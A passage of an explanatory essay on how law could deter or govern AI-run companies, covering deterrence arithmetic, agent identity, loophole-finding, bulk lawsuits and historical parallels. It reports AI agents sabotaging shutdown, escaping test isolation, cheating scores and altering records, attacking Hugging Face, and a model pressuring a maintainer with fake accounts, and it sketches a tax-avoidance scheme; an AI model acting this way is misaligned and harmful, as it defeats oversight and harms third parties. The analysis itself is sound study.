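Splitting matters most for a rich entity. If the entity keeps $5 million in one company, it can expect to lose more from the fraud than it gains. Once it has divided the money among ten companies, the fraud pays eight times the expected loss, unless someone can prove in court that the ten companies are one business. Yampolskiy describes an extreme version, a "suicidal corporation" that another company forms to do something illegal and then cease to exist. The company that formed it keeps its assets and its clean record.

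The value of A should include future profits that the state can stop by closing the business. A firm with a licence, regular customers and a good reputation can lose far more than its bank balance. Software that can reopen under a new name the next day loses little more than a registration fee, at least if its customers don't care who they buy from.

### Ruthlessness, deterrence and replication

Each of LoPucki's three reasons for fearing algorithmic entities affects a different part of this calculation.

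Most people pass up some profitable crimes because they would feel guilty, so the law does not have to make every crime unprofitable. Software might understand that an action would hurt people and still be indifferent. It would then commit every offence whose expected penalty was too small to outweigh the gain.

Punishment is less likely to deter an algorithmic entity than a human controller, because software cannot be imprisoned. Software also escapes pressure from colleagues, friends and relatives, who can press a human controller to give up a plan that is lawful but abhorrent. LoPucki's most extreme examples are a coup and a bombing, in which human planners risk their lives and an algorithmic entity would risk only the resources it spent.

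The threat of destruction may not deter software that preserves itself only as a means to its goal. Citing the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, LoPucki gives the example of a program built to maximise widget production. Its best plan might be to commission a widget factory and then destroy itself. No later penalty could affect it, and the threat of one would deter it beforehand only if the authorities could also close the factory.

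Replication reduces what each company can lose, as in the table, and also protects the group. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of banning algorithmic entities. If an entity had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. The chance that at least one survives is about 65 percent if the ten decisions are independent, and lower if legislatures tend to imitate one another.

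LoPucki also thought that copies of a program could cooperate without an agreement, because each could predict what the others would do by examining its own code. Such cooperation could be hard to prosecute as conspiracy or price-fixing, since prosecutors usually have to prove an agreement. His argument fits a simple program better than a present-day AI agent, because two copies of the same language model can act quite differently once they have read different instructions and messages.

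### Tying an action to a human

The calculation assumes that a court knows whom to punish. If the authorities detect half of all frauds but trace only one in five of those to the right offender, p falls to 10 percent. Deterring the $2 million fraud would then require a penalty of more than $20 million.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. An AI assistant offers to speed up a slow home internet connection, and the householder taps "Yes". The assistant, a future version of Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself. Some copies consult a service that runs on another company's model. A group of small open-source models examines the home network, and Amazon's Alexa helps to coordinate the work. Twenty minutes later, Alexa announces that the connection can improve by 60 percent.

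After three months, two FBI agents visit because the house has been using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's, which is a federal crime. The householder asks the assistant to investigate. An agent that identified itself as a version of Claude approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it. The small models no longer exist. An outside network-mapping service also took part, but its operator claims its AIs only relay what users send them.

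Arbel and colleagues propose *thin identity*, which would connect each of these agents to a human principal. They compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. An inquiry could not start without it, though it would not settle who is guilty. Investigators need to know who sent which agent before they can tell a crime from carelessness. One user may have deliberately set a trap that an innocent copy of Claude fell into, or nobody may have meant any harm and one agent wrongly assured the others that the networks were open to the public.

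People who use AI agents also have a reason to hide this information. Even a careful user may be liable for what an agent does, so every user is a little safer if nobody can trace the agent. Human criminals use subsidiaries and stolen names to hide, but Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting another copy of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or creating a corporate one.

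They argue that thin identity would still be insufficient, because the human may be dead, abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find. Even a human who is present and solvent may have taken every reasonable precaution. They cite an experiment by David Byrd (2025) in which AI agents that had learned to trade shares began to manipulate the market by driving up prices and then selling, although nobody had asked them to.

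Their analogy is a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law may make Wal-Mart pay if it encouraged the employee or hired carelessly, but it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart and not the killer. The employee knows what he plans to do and can simply choose not to do it.

The analogy between an AI agent's owner and an employer works well for information but less well for control. The owner can often come close to reading the agent's messages from every hour of the day, rewriting its motives and switching it off, and Wal-Mart cannot do this with an employee. Making the owner pay should therefore prevent more harm than making an employer pay. This advantage disappears for an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's strict sense, because nobody has authority over the software. Investigators might trace the company back to the person who launched it, but punishing that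 person years later would not change what the software does next.

### Deciding which AI agent to punish

The alternative is to penalize the software. This requires *thick identity*, which Arbel and colleagues define as sorting AI systems into separate, lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals. They explain why with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna gets the blame whenever either twin behaves badly.

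If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. But if each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and give Betty all her money, leaving a court nothing to seize. The law should treat the twins as two agents when their goals are separate and as one agent when they are shared. Treating two agents as one would punish someone whose loss does not matter to the offender, while treating one agent as two would let the offender hide half its assets.

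Courts have faced a version of this problem. In a Brazilian paternity case, a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

A court could make copies of a program jointly liable for each other's offences. This works if the copies share a goal, because the group can no longer protect its money by moving it between companies. But if their goals differ, joint liability can ruin businesses that did nothing wrong. It also weakens each copy's reason to obey the law, since it may have to pay for the others' offences anyway.

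It is hard to tell which AI agents count as the same entity. Copies of one model may have received different instructions, and agents built on rival companies' models may be working together. An agent can also change gradually, through new instructions and model updates, until nothing of the original remains. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal numbers, so investigators have to infer them from behaviour, but two copies may behave alike for different reasons.

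Experiments by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues describe, hint that even the wording of an instruction can affect what an agent tries to protect. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" rather than "yourself" shut down. Several models resisted more after reading that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

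Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. If so, destroying one copy would be a weak punishment. But small changes in wording affect language models in many ways, so these results are weak evidence of a stable attitude to copies. Arbel and colleagues designed their proposal, the A-corp, to avoid the question by giving agents a reason to sort themselves into companies with shared goals.

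### How AI agents behaved in 2026

Two incidents from July 2026, and the investigations that followed, are relevant to how current agents respond to rules and penalties, though neither incident involved a company or a fine.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident at OpenAI in July. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

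OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

The agents believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any that had cheated. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the expected penalty still affected their behaviour. They found a shortcut to the right answers within hours but thought it would be useless unless they could make it look legitimate, so they looked for ways to hide the cheating. In terms of the deterrence condition, they tried to lower p instead of giving up G. At least 20 percent of the agents in the data showed a clear interest in altering their own records,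 and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained altered entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could find.

Agents that thought they had already disqualified themselves behaved much like judgment-proof defendants. Other agents recruited them for experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks but would give the group information. One recruiter argued that such an agent had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others. A company that expects to lose everything for its first offence has just as little reason to avoid a second.

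Most of the agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their "peers". METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them soon took part. At least one agent refused because it considered the attack malicious.

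Counting the offenders in the incident would also be hard. Some agents sacrificed their own tasks for the group, as one of the twins might, while others got into conflicts over shared tools. One agent, which had chosen its own name, gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Neither one offender nor 1,200 would fully describe the group, which coordinated its work despite the conflicts and the refusal.

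Courts rely on punishing one offender to discourage others, but news of an offence led more of these agents to take part. One agent found a weakness in Hugging Face, another confirmed it and posted the result, and hundreds then dropped other projects to join the attack. Agents that reached the message board during the attack also joined quickly. Publicity about an offence might therefore spread the method faster than a penalty discourages its use.

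The agents were trying to avoid losing a score. They owned nothing, so the incident cannot show how software would react to losing its assets. The main model involved was an unreleased one that OpenAI called "highly-persistent", and other models may give up sooner. METR's percentages are estimates, and it had to rely on AI tools, which it described as often unreliable, to analyse so many transcripts.

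The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

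AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer would have seen several strangers agreeing, though one agent controlled all the accounts. No real-world harm followed. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team discovered the incident after noticing unusual data transfers from its own systems. An algorithmic entity would have no human security team to notice such activity.

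The institute then replayed the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. In separate simulations AISI described in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

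The replays tested whether knowing about harm restrains a model, not whether a fine would, but a similar gap could weaken a fine. Software that is 90 percent sure its surroundings are simulated, and pursues its task just as hard either way, would treat a real 50 percent chance of punishment as a 5 percent chance. Deterring the $2 million fraud would then take a penalty of more than $40 million.

### Companies that treat fines as a cost

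A company has no body either. The eighteenth-century English judge Lord Thurlow reputedly asked how anyone could expect a conscience of a corporation, which has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". In 1981, the American law professor John Coffee called the problem in this section's first example the "deterrence trap". When an offence is hard to detect, the fine needed to deter it can exceed everything the company owns.

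Human-run companies also split up to protect their assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. Rich companies with human directors can also already break the law and simply pay the fines, as Yampolskiy fears very rich AI-run entities would do.

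Those directors would not be certain to go to prison either. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), Brandon Garrett studied cases from 2001 to 2014 in which American prosecutors settled with a company instead of convicting it. Prosecutors charged individual officers or employees in only about a third of those cases. In the first example, prison deterred the fraud only if at least three in four of the controllers caught by the police were imprisoned. Replacing executives with software would therefore remove less deterrence at large companies than LoPucki implies. The loss would be greater at a small firm, where one owner usually made the decision and prosecutors can prove it.

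A penalty on a company can also affect the people in it without sending anyone to prison. When a court fines a bank, the managers responsible may lose their bonuses, their jobs and any chance of another job in banking, even if no prosecutor charges them. A fine on an algorithmic entity reduces the money available for its goal but doesn't threaten anyone's career.

Human staff also make detection more likely. A fraud that needs the help of twenty employees gives the police twenty possible witnesses, any of whom might talk out of conscience, resentment or fear of prosecution. An entity that uses copies of one program can run the same fraud without telling any person what it is for. Copies can refuse to help with a crime, as one agent in the Hugging Face attack did, but hundreds of other agents took part in that attack.

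Human-run companies also have limited assets, a problem the law has never solved. Software makes it worse by removing the people who could be personally punished or called as witnesses, and by making it cheaper to split the assets.

### Whether software would respond better than people

Arbel and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from LoPucki. They think fines should deter an agent that pursues its goals competently, because such an agent already adjusts to obstacles and costs. It tries another method when one fails and moves its work elsewhere when a computer is too slow, and a fine is one more cost to adjust to. A fine can work even if nobody has trained the agent to respect the law, as long as the agent learns of the fine and paying it would hinder its goal.

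Arbel and colleagues point out that even *E. coli* bacteria change direction in response to nutrients and toxins. They also built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal consequences and watch language models adjust their choices. The demonstration is useful, but a model that responds to an immediate penalty may still ignore one that is distant or uncertain.

Punishment deters people imperfectly, so they are a low standard of comparison for software. Many offenders are angry, drunk or unaware of the penalty when they break the law, and criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Software could read every relevant statute and calculate the expected loss from breaking the law before each decision. When that loss exceeded the gain, it might obey more consistently than any human manager.

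An adequate penalty would deter software that responded only to money more reliably than it deters people, but the software would break the law just as consistently when the gain exceeded the expected loss. In the first example, the fraud earns $2 million and the expected loss is $0.5 million. Many people would still refuse to commit it because it is wrong or because they would be ashamed if their families found out, but the software would commit it every time.

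Current agents do not calculate that reliably. The agent in Anthropic's office shop announced that it would end its discounts but offered them again within days, and Mythos 5 attacked people it could describe as real. Better models may be more consistent, which would strengthen Arbel and colleagues' argument but also make any gap in the penalties more dangerous.

A legislature that relied on fines would have to make sure that the entity had enough to lose. To deter the $2 million fraud at a 50 percent chance of detection, it would have to require the entity to keep more than $4 million where a court could seize it and the entity could not move it once an investigation began. If the authorities raised the chance of detecting the fraud and identifying the culprit to 80 percent, the threshold would fall to $2.5 million. Few small businesses, whether run by humans or software, could afford to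 set aside either sum.

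## Influence over courts, legislatures and the content of law

A company that cannot afford the penalty for breaking a rule may do better to find a lawful way around it or get it changed. Human-run companies do both. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes three roles in which AI agents could do the same.

AI agents are *subjects* of law when they act in ways that the law allows or forbids, even though it does not recognise them as persons. They are *consumers* of law when they use contracts and courts to carry out their tasks, and *producers and enforcers* of law when they draft statutes, interpret them and decide whom to penalise. These roles can overlap, as in Kolt's example of an agent that uses its influence over cryptocurrency rules to loosen them so that it can trade more freely.

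Kolt points out that an AI agent without a company has no standing to sue and may have to hire a human to act for it.

Kolt also asks why a subject of law would obey it. The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin saw laws as commands backed by threats. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised lawyers to look at the law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him. H. L. A. Hart thought a working legal system also needed people who accept its rules as a standard for their own conduct, even when nobody is checking.

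The threat of punishment does not constrain an agent that stays within the letter of the law. Kolt borrows an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI system the world's laws and financial data and tells it to make as much profit as it legally can. A court would have nothing to punish, and people might never notice the loopholes the system had found. Hart's attitude would help, but Kolt considers it an open question whether developers can build agents that have it.

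### Searching for loopholes

Yampolskiy calls this kind of search legal-system hacking. He expects AI to draft contracts with hidden traps and to find "zero-day" loopholes, a computer security term for flaws that nobody has had time to fix. The American tax code is about 4,000 pages long, or 75,000 with the official regulations and rulings, which is more than any lawyer can read.

Tax is also where researchers have tested the idea most directly. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, 2025) assembled 36 known American tax schemes, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct. They gave two AI models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked each for a scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable one in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in seven.

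One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer and some partners put money into a fund, which makes two opposite bets, so that one loses what the other gains. The fund closes the losing bet while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. The partners then add money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, and the fund closes the winning bet. Suppose one bet loses $10 million and the other gains $10 million, and the taxpayer's share falls from 80 to 20 percent. The taxpayer can claim $8 million of the loss but reports only $2 million of the gain, although the fund breaks even. The partners have a net gain of $6 million, so the scheme saves money only if their tax rate is lower than the taxpayer's.

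A scheme like this can be worth trying even if it would fail in court. Blair-Stanek and colleagues explain that a taxpayer who discloses a scheme with a "reasonable basis" in law may avoid penalties, and so may owe little more than the original tax and interest if the authorities object.

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, studied flaws in the law that could disrupt a government. Their main example is the Australian crisis of 2017, when several members of parliament discovered that they held a second citizenship, which the constitution had prohibited for members since 1901. They asked lawyers to plant comparable flaws in real legislation, then tested whether six AI models could find them. The best model scored 10 percent. But that model dates from mid-2025, and o1-preview is older still, so neither experiment is a good guide to what models can do now.

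Sadler and Sherburn define a legal zero-day as a flaw that takes effect without a lawsuit, but their own example only partly fits. Some Australian senators resigned at once, while the deputy prime minister, Barnaby Joyce, kept his seat until the High Court ruled against him that October. Unlike a computer, which runs faulty code exactly as written, a judge can decide that a statute does not permit what its wording seems to allow. American courts can also disregard a transaction whose only real purpose is to save tax, which might defeat o1-preview's scheme.

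Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model would exploit loopholes that nobody had asked it to find. They reconstructed 32 real sets of rules from before officials closed known loopholes in them. They trained a model by rewarding plans that scored well under those rules in a simulation, and whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it. The model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that institutions had later closed. Under airline ticket rules, for instance, it planned to book a cheaper flight that continued past the real destination, get off at the stopover, and carry only hand luggage so that no checked bag would continue without the passenger.

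The 61 percent is less striking because the same model found 54 percent without extra training when the researchers sampled as many plans from it. Its original training data may also have described some of the loopholes. The results on safeguards are more worrying. Models often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused requests for a high score. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first exploit but hardly reduced the number the model eventually found. An entity told only to make money might therefore search for loopholes even if nobody intended it to.

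Rich companies already pay tax lawyers, many of whom charge more than $1,000 an hour, to search for legal loopholes. AI makes that search cheaper for everyone. Removing the human from the company does not improve the search, but it does remove someone who might have refused to use the loopholes it found.

### Filing lawsuits in bulk

Yampolskiy also predicts litigation attacks modelled on denial-of-service attacks, in which someone overloads a website with requests. American courts are already receiving many more lawsuits from people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share brought by such people rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent afterwards. Their filings rose from about 4,150 to about 6,420 a quarter, while filings by lawyers fell slightly.

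Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found almost the same increase in a larger set of cases. They also found that docket entries in these cases (the motions, orders and other papers a court records) had risen by 158 percent per court. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that a firm that defends employers counted 49 percent more employment lawsuits by people without lawyers in 2025.

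AI is a likely but unproven cause of the increase. Cohen-Sasson studied the wording of complaints in two categories where the increase was especially large, and estimated that about 14 percent of those written without a court form showed signs of AI drafting. The share may be higher in state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found such signs in more than a third of the 2026 civil lawsuits they examined in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* cautions that it is hard to prove AI is causing a surge in cases.

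The AI-drafted complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61 percent of those whose cases had ended, compared with 54 percent of the others. Cohen-Sasson found no sign that they won more often. An attacker could still use bad complaints to slow a court down, because a judge has to read each one before dismissing it. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that the federal judge Patrick Schiltz called the trend an existential threat to the federal courts. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia warned that courts cannot give irrelevant AI filings unlimited attention (Mach 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). But Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests that AI might be helping people reach court who could not do so before, so part of the increase may be good.

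A company could not easily file large numbers of lawsuits in American federal courts. It must appear through a licensed lawyer, whom a judge can penalize for bringing frivolous claims, although Yampolskiy assumes that it can act as its own lawyer. Each lawsuit also costs about $400 to file, so a thousand would cost $400,000 before lawyers' fees. An algorithmic entity would find it easier to use small-claims courts, many of which let companies appear without a lawyer, or to help human plaintiffs sue its opponents.

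An AI-controlled entity could also make money from legal claims that never reach a judge. If defending a claim costs $20,000, a defendant may pay $5,000 to settle it. An entity that sent 1,000 such demands would collect $250,000 if one recipient in twenty paid. Human-owned companies that buy patents to demand fees already work this way.

Replication would weaken the usual remedy for repeated baseless lawsuits. A judge can order a person who files too many to get permission before filing again, as Schiltz has done with one litigant. But the order binds a named person, and software could bring the next case through a new company.

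### Money and political speech

Yampolskiy fears that very rich AI-run companies would buy politicians, and writes that the US Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* (2010) permits unlimited corporate donations to them. In fact, the decision lets companies spend without limit on political messages only if they act independently of the candidate. Companies still cannot give their own money to candidates for federal office, but they can give unlimited sums to *super PACs*, groups that campaign independently. Super PACs must disclose their donors, but the named donor may be an obscure LLC. Federal law also bars foreign companies from spending on American elections. That ban would apply to an entity registered in the Cayman Islands, but probably not to one that the same software had formed and run in Delaware.

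Companies can also use their right to free speech in court. Brakel expects that AI systems with this right would challenge even modest rules, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content, and thinks some challenges might succeed.

Political money does not reliably buy results. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the US midterm elections of November 2026, and groups that campaigned for AI safety did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). One election is weak evidence, but it fits earlier research. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose.

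Lobbying is more likely to succeed when few voters are paying attention, as when American states abolished the rule against perpetuities. An algorithmic entity would benefit from similarly obscure changes, such as a clause confirming that an LLC can exist indefinitely without members. It could hire human lobbyists to seek such a change, and it would need to succeed in only one jurisdiction that depends on registration fees.

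Software can also imitate public support. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, and one college student had generated 7.7 million. Many were easy to recognise because they repeated the same text, but current language models could write each one differently. The damage would still be limited where officials weigh the arguments in the comments instead of counting them.

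### Drafting laws and deciding cases

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The councillor who proposed it told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after the vote. Kolt reports that the United Arab Emirates intends to use AI to write laws nationally, and that the US Department of Transportation is reportedly planning to draft regulations with it. Some American judges use AI to research cases and draft opinions. In 2025 two federal judges admitted that their staff had used it on rulings that contained errors.

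Kolt's main concern about the content of law is that only a handful of companies make the leading models. If one agent drafts a statute and another interprets it, both may run on the same model and share its values and mistakes. Kolt calls the result a "legal monoculture". An algorithmic entity could exploit this by testing thousands of versions of an argument on the model a judge uses and submitting the most persuasive. The tactic would work only if the judge relied on the model's opinion rather than using it to find cases.

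AI models have already helped write rules for themselves. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes how its Claude models should behave, and credits several Claude models with contributing to it, often by writing first drafts. The constitution is company policy, not law, and the models contributed because Anthropic's staff invited them to.

Kolt also expects AI lawmaking to strain the *rule of law*, the principle that public and stable rules should bind everyone, including the government. Rules might change faster than people could learn them, or rest on reasoning people could not understand. They might require precautions no human could take. Some might adapt to each case as it arose, leaving no general rule for anyone to know in advance.

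Enforcement could become too effective. Authorities now detect only some offences, which leaves room for civil disobedience and for people who break a law to challenge it in court. AI agents that watched everyone could penalize even trivial offences immediately. Yampolskiy describes a private version of this danger, in which an AI-run company collects evidence of people's tax evasion or speeding and threatens to report them.

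Most of these dangers depend on governments choosing to hand work to AI, and would exist even if no AI system controlled a company. Officials can reverse that choice as long as they still have staff who know how to do the work.

### Whether institutions would still need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this kind of control without any AI system seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state needs workers who pay taxes, soldiers who follow orders and citizens who put up with its rule, so people can bargain by striking, refusing to serve, leaving or voting.

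AI would weaken each of these threats as it replaced human work. A government that raised most of its revenue from automated businesses would lose less if its citizens stopped working, and one with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing orders. No one would have to plan this, because each employer would replace people when AI was cheaper, leaving those who object with less and less to withhold. According to a passage that Kolt quotes, the legal system could become incomprehensible to humans along the way.

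Oil states are a partial test of this argument, because they too can pay for a government without taxing many workers. Several are rich autocracies, which supports the argument, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people are another counterexample, since they do little paid work but politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. People can evidently keep their rights after the economy stops needing them, at least while others are willing to enforce those rights.

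Human-owned firms that replaced their workers would have the same effect, so this argument does not depend on algorithmic entities. Ownerless companies could make the effect worse in one respect, because their profits need not reach any human.

### Whether human law would stay sovereign

Chesterman asks whether the human legal order would remain sovereign if superintelligence arrived. Licences, liability and punishment depend on a state's ability to compel obedience. A superintelligence might predict and block every attempt to restrain it, or manipulate the officials responsible for restraining it. People would then have to ask whether AI systems would grant them legal recognition, rather than whether to grant it to AI systems.

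Chesterman sets out four possible responses. States could reserve legal personality for humans and human institutions, or make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could let AI systems act on behalf of humans but never in their own name. Or they could agree an international charter, so that no country changed the legal status of AI unilaterally. Only the ban on building such machines addresses his question directly. The other three are rules about legal status, which a system that could defeat any attempt to restrain it could ignore.

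*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that the law is already losing control of autonomous AI, which is becoming neither legal nor illegal because it is not a legal person and sanctions do not influence it. The argument applies poorly to algorithmic entities. A company is a legal person, so a court can rule that it broke the law and take its money. Current agents are not indifferent to sanctions either, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths to avoid disqualification. Veitch argues more persuasively that governments would be reluctant to enforce the law against suppliers of AI that they have come to depend on and cannot easily remove.

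### The East India Companies

Companies have taken over the work of governments before. In 1602 the Dutch parliament, the States General, gave the Dutch East India Company a monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia and the power to build forts, keep soldiers and make treaties. The company seized Jakarta in 1619 and ruled its Asian possessions from there.

The English East India Company received its charter in 1600 as a trading monopoly, and later kings let it raise troops, mint coins and wage war. Its army won control of Bengal in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, which gave it the revenue of a state. By 1803 it had about 260,000 soldiers, commonly estimated to be twice as many as the British army had.

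The company also tried to influence Parliament. An inquiry in 1695 found that it had paid large bribes to politicians, and Parliament sent the company's former governor to the Tower of London. In 1783 the company campaigned against a bill that would have put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The House of Lords rejected the bill after the king intervened, and the government fell.

Parliament took control in stages.

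| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the nearly bankrupt company £1.4 million and began to regulate its rule in India |
| 1784 | Put its political decisions under a board of government ministers |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade and left it only as an administrator |
| 1858 | Transferred its government of India to the Crown after a major rebellion |

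The Dutch company ended sooner. War with Britain ruined its finances, the Dutch state nationalised it in 1796, and its charter lapsed at the end of 1799. The state took over its territory and debts.

Both states recovered control, which counts against the view that a company can permanently escape the law that created it. But Britain took 93 years from the grant of 1765 to do so, and millions of people in Bengal died in a famine soon after the company began to tax them. Indians still did not control their own government after the change, because the Crown replaced the company as their ruler.

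Parliament had power over the British East India Company because the company needed a loan, had to renew its charter about every twenty years, and had directors in London whom Parliament could question or imprison. An algorithmic entity might be solvent, permanently registered and run by software without directors, which would leave Parliament with none of these advantages. Brakel adds that the Dutch East India Company could act only as fast as its human officers. Employees of both companies also traded for themselves, often at their employers' expense. Copies of one program that shared a goal might be less likely to work against the company.

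In other ways the comparison is reassuring. The East India Companies became governments because states gave them monopolies and the right to use force in places about six months away by ship. Registering an LLC gives an algorithmic entity neither. To rule territory, it would also need an army, and people would probably notice it raising one.

### How states can respond

States can use the same tools as the companies they regulate. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their tax schemes to researchers at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and published only five. Their larger project, Shelter Check, aims to find tax schemes before accountants and lawyers do, according to *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023). *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype with a similar purpose. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports that the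 IRS was pursuing 68 AI projects that year, 27 of them for enforcement. Liu and colleagues suggest running their loophole search on new rules before the rules take effect, with human experts checking the results.

However, governments are likely to be slower than their opponents. Cohen-Sasson notes that anyone can start using a chatbot at once, while courts have to deal with procurement rules, ethical standards and doubts about reliability. Loopholes also take longer to fix than to find. Liu and colleagues' model exploited a loophole in a 1984 American drug patent law that Congress did not close until 2003, then exploited others that Congress was still debating in 2026.

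In the simulation, many new rules blocked only one version of a scheme, and the model found another. A legislature could instead tell courts to disregard any transaction without a genuine business purpose, which would cover schemes nobody had thought of yet. But honest businesses would face uncertainty because they could no longer rely on the exact wording of the law.

Humans have also been behind every case observed so far. People without lawyers filed the lawsuits, human-run firms paid for the campaigns, and a councillor asked ChatGPT to draft the law on water meters. Most of the tools in this section would be just as useful to a human-run company, which usually has better political connections. But when such a company lobbies against a law, legislators can summon its executives and question them under oath about what they want and whom they have paid. An algorithmic entity could send a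 lawyer who might know only what the software had disclosed.

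## Laws that refuse or grant legal status to AI

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 for a resolution asking the European Commission to consider new liability rules for robots. The options included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a special legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

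*Electronic personality* was meant to help victims by letting them claim against the robot when nobody could show which programmer, owner or user had been careless. But a robot has no money unless someone gives it some, so victims would still have depended on insurance or a fund, and either can pay them even if the robot is not a legal person.

More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the resolution in a 2018 open letter. They thought it overestimated what robots could do, and some feared that manufacturers would use the new status to escape responsibility. They also argued that company law offered no model for this status, because a company has humans who represent and direct it, and a robot does not. Companies normally do have such people, but Bayern had argued in 2014 that an American LLC could do without them.

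The Commission never proposed electronic personality. In 2019 its expert group concluded that existing people and companies could and should answer for the harm that AI causes. The Parliament changed its position and declared in October 2020 that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

The EU instead extended its rules on defective products to software, in a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by an algorithmic entity could therefore sue the developer of its model, even if the entity had no money. The directive would not help a customer cheated by the entity, because it covers injury and damaged property but not money lost to fraud. It also exempts free software developed outside any business.

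### American bans on AI personhood

At least three US states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 law provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota amended its general definition of a person in 2023 to exclude AI. Under Utah's 2024 law, government bodies may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" an AI.

The three laws were probably aimed mainly at campaigns for legal rights for rivers, lakes and animals. All three exclude animals and parts of the natural environment as well as AI, and Utah's list extends to plants, weather and astronomical objects. Legislators who wanted to stop the campaigns added AI to the list.

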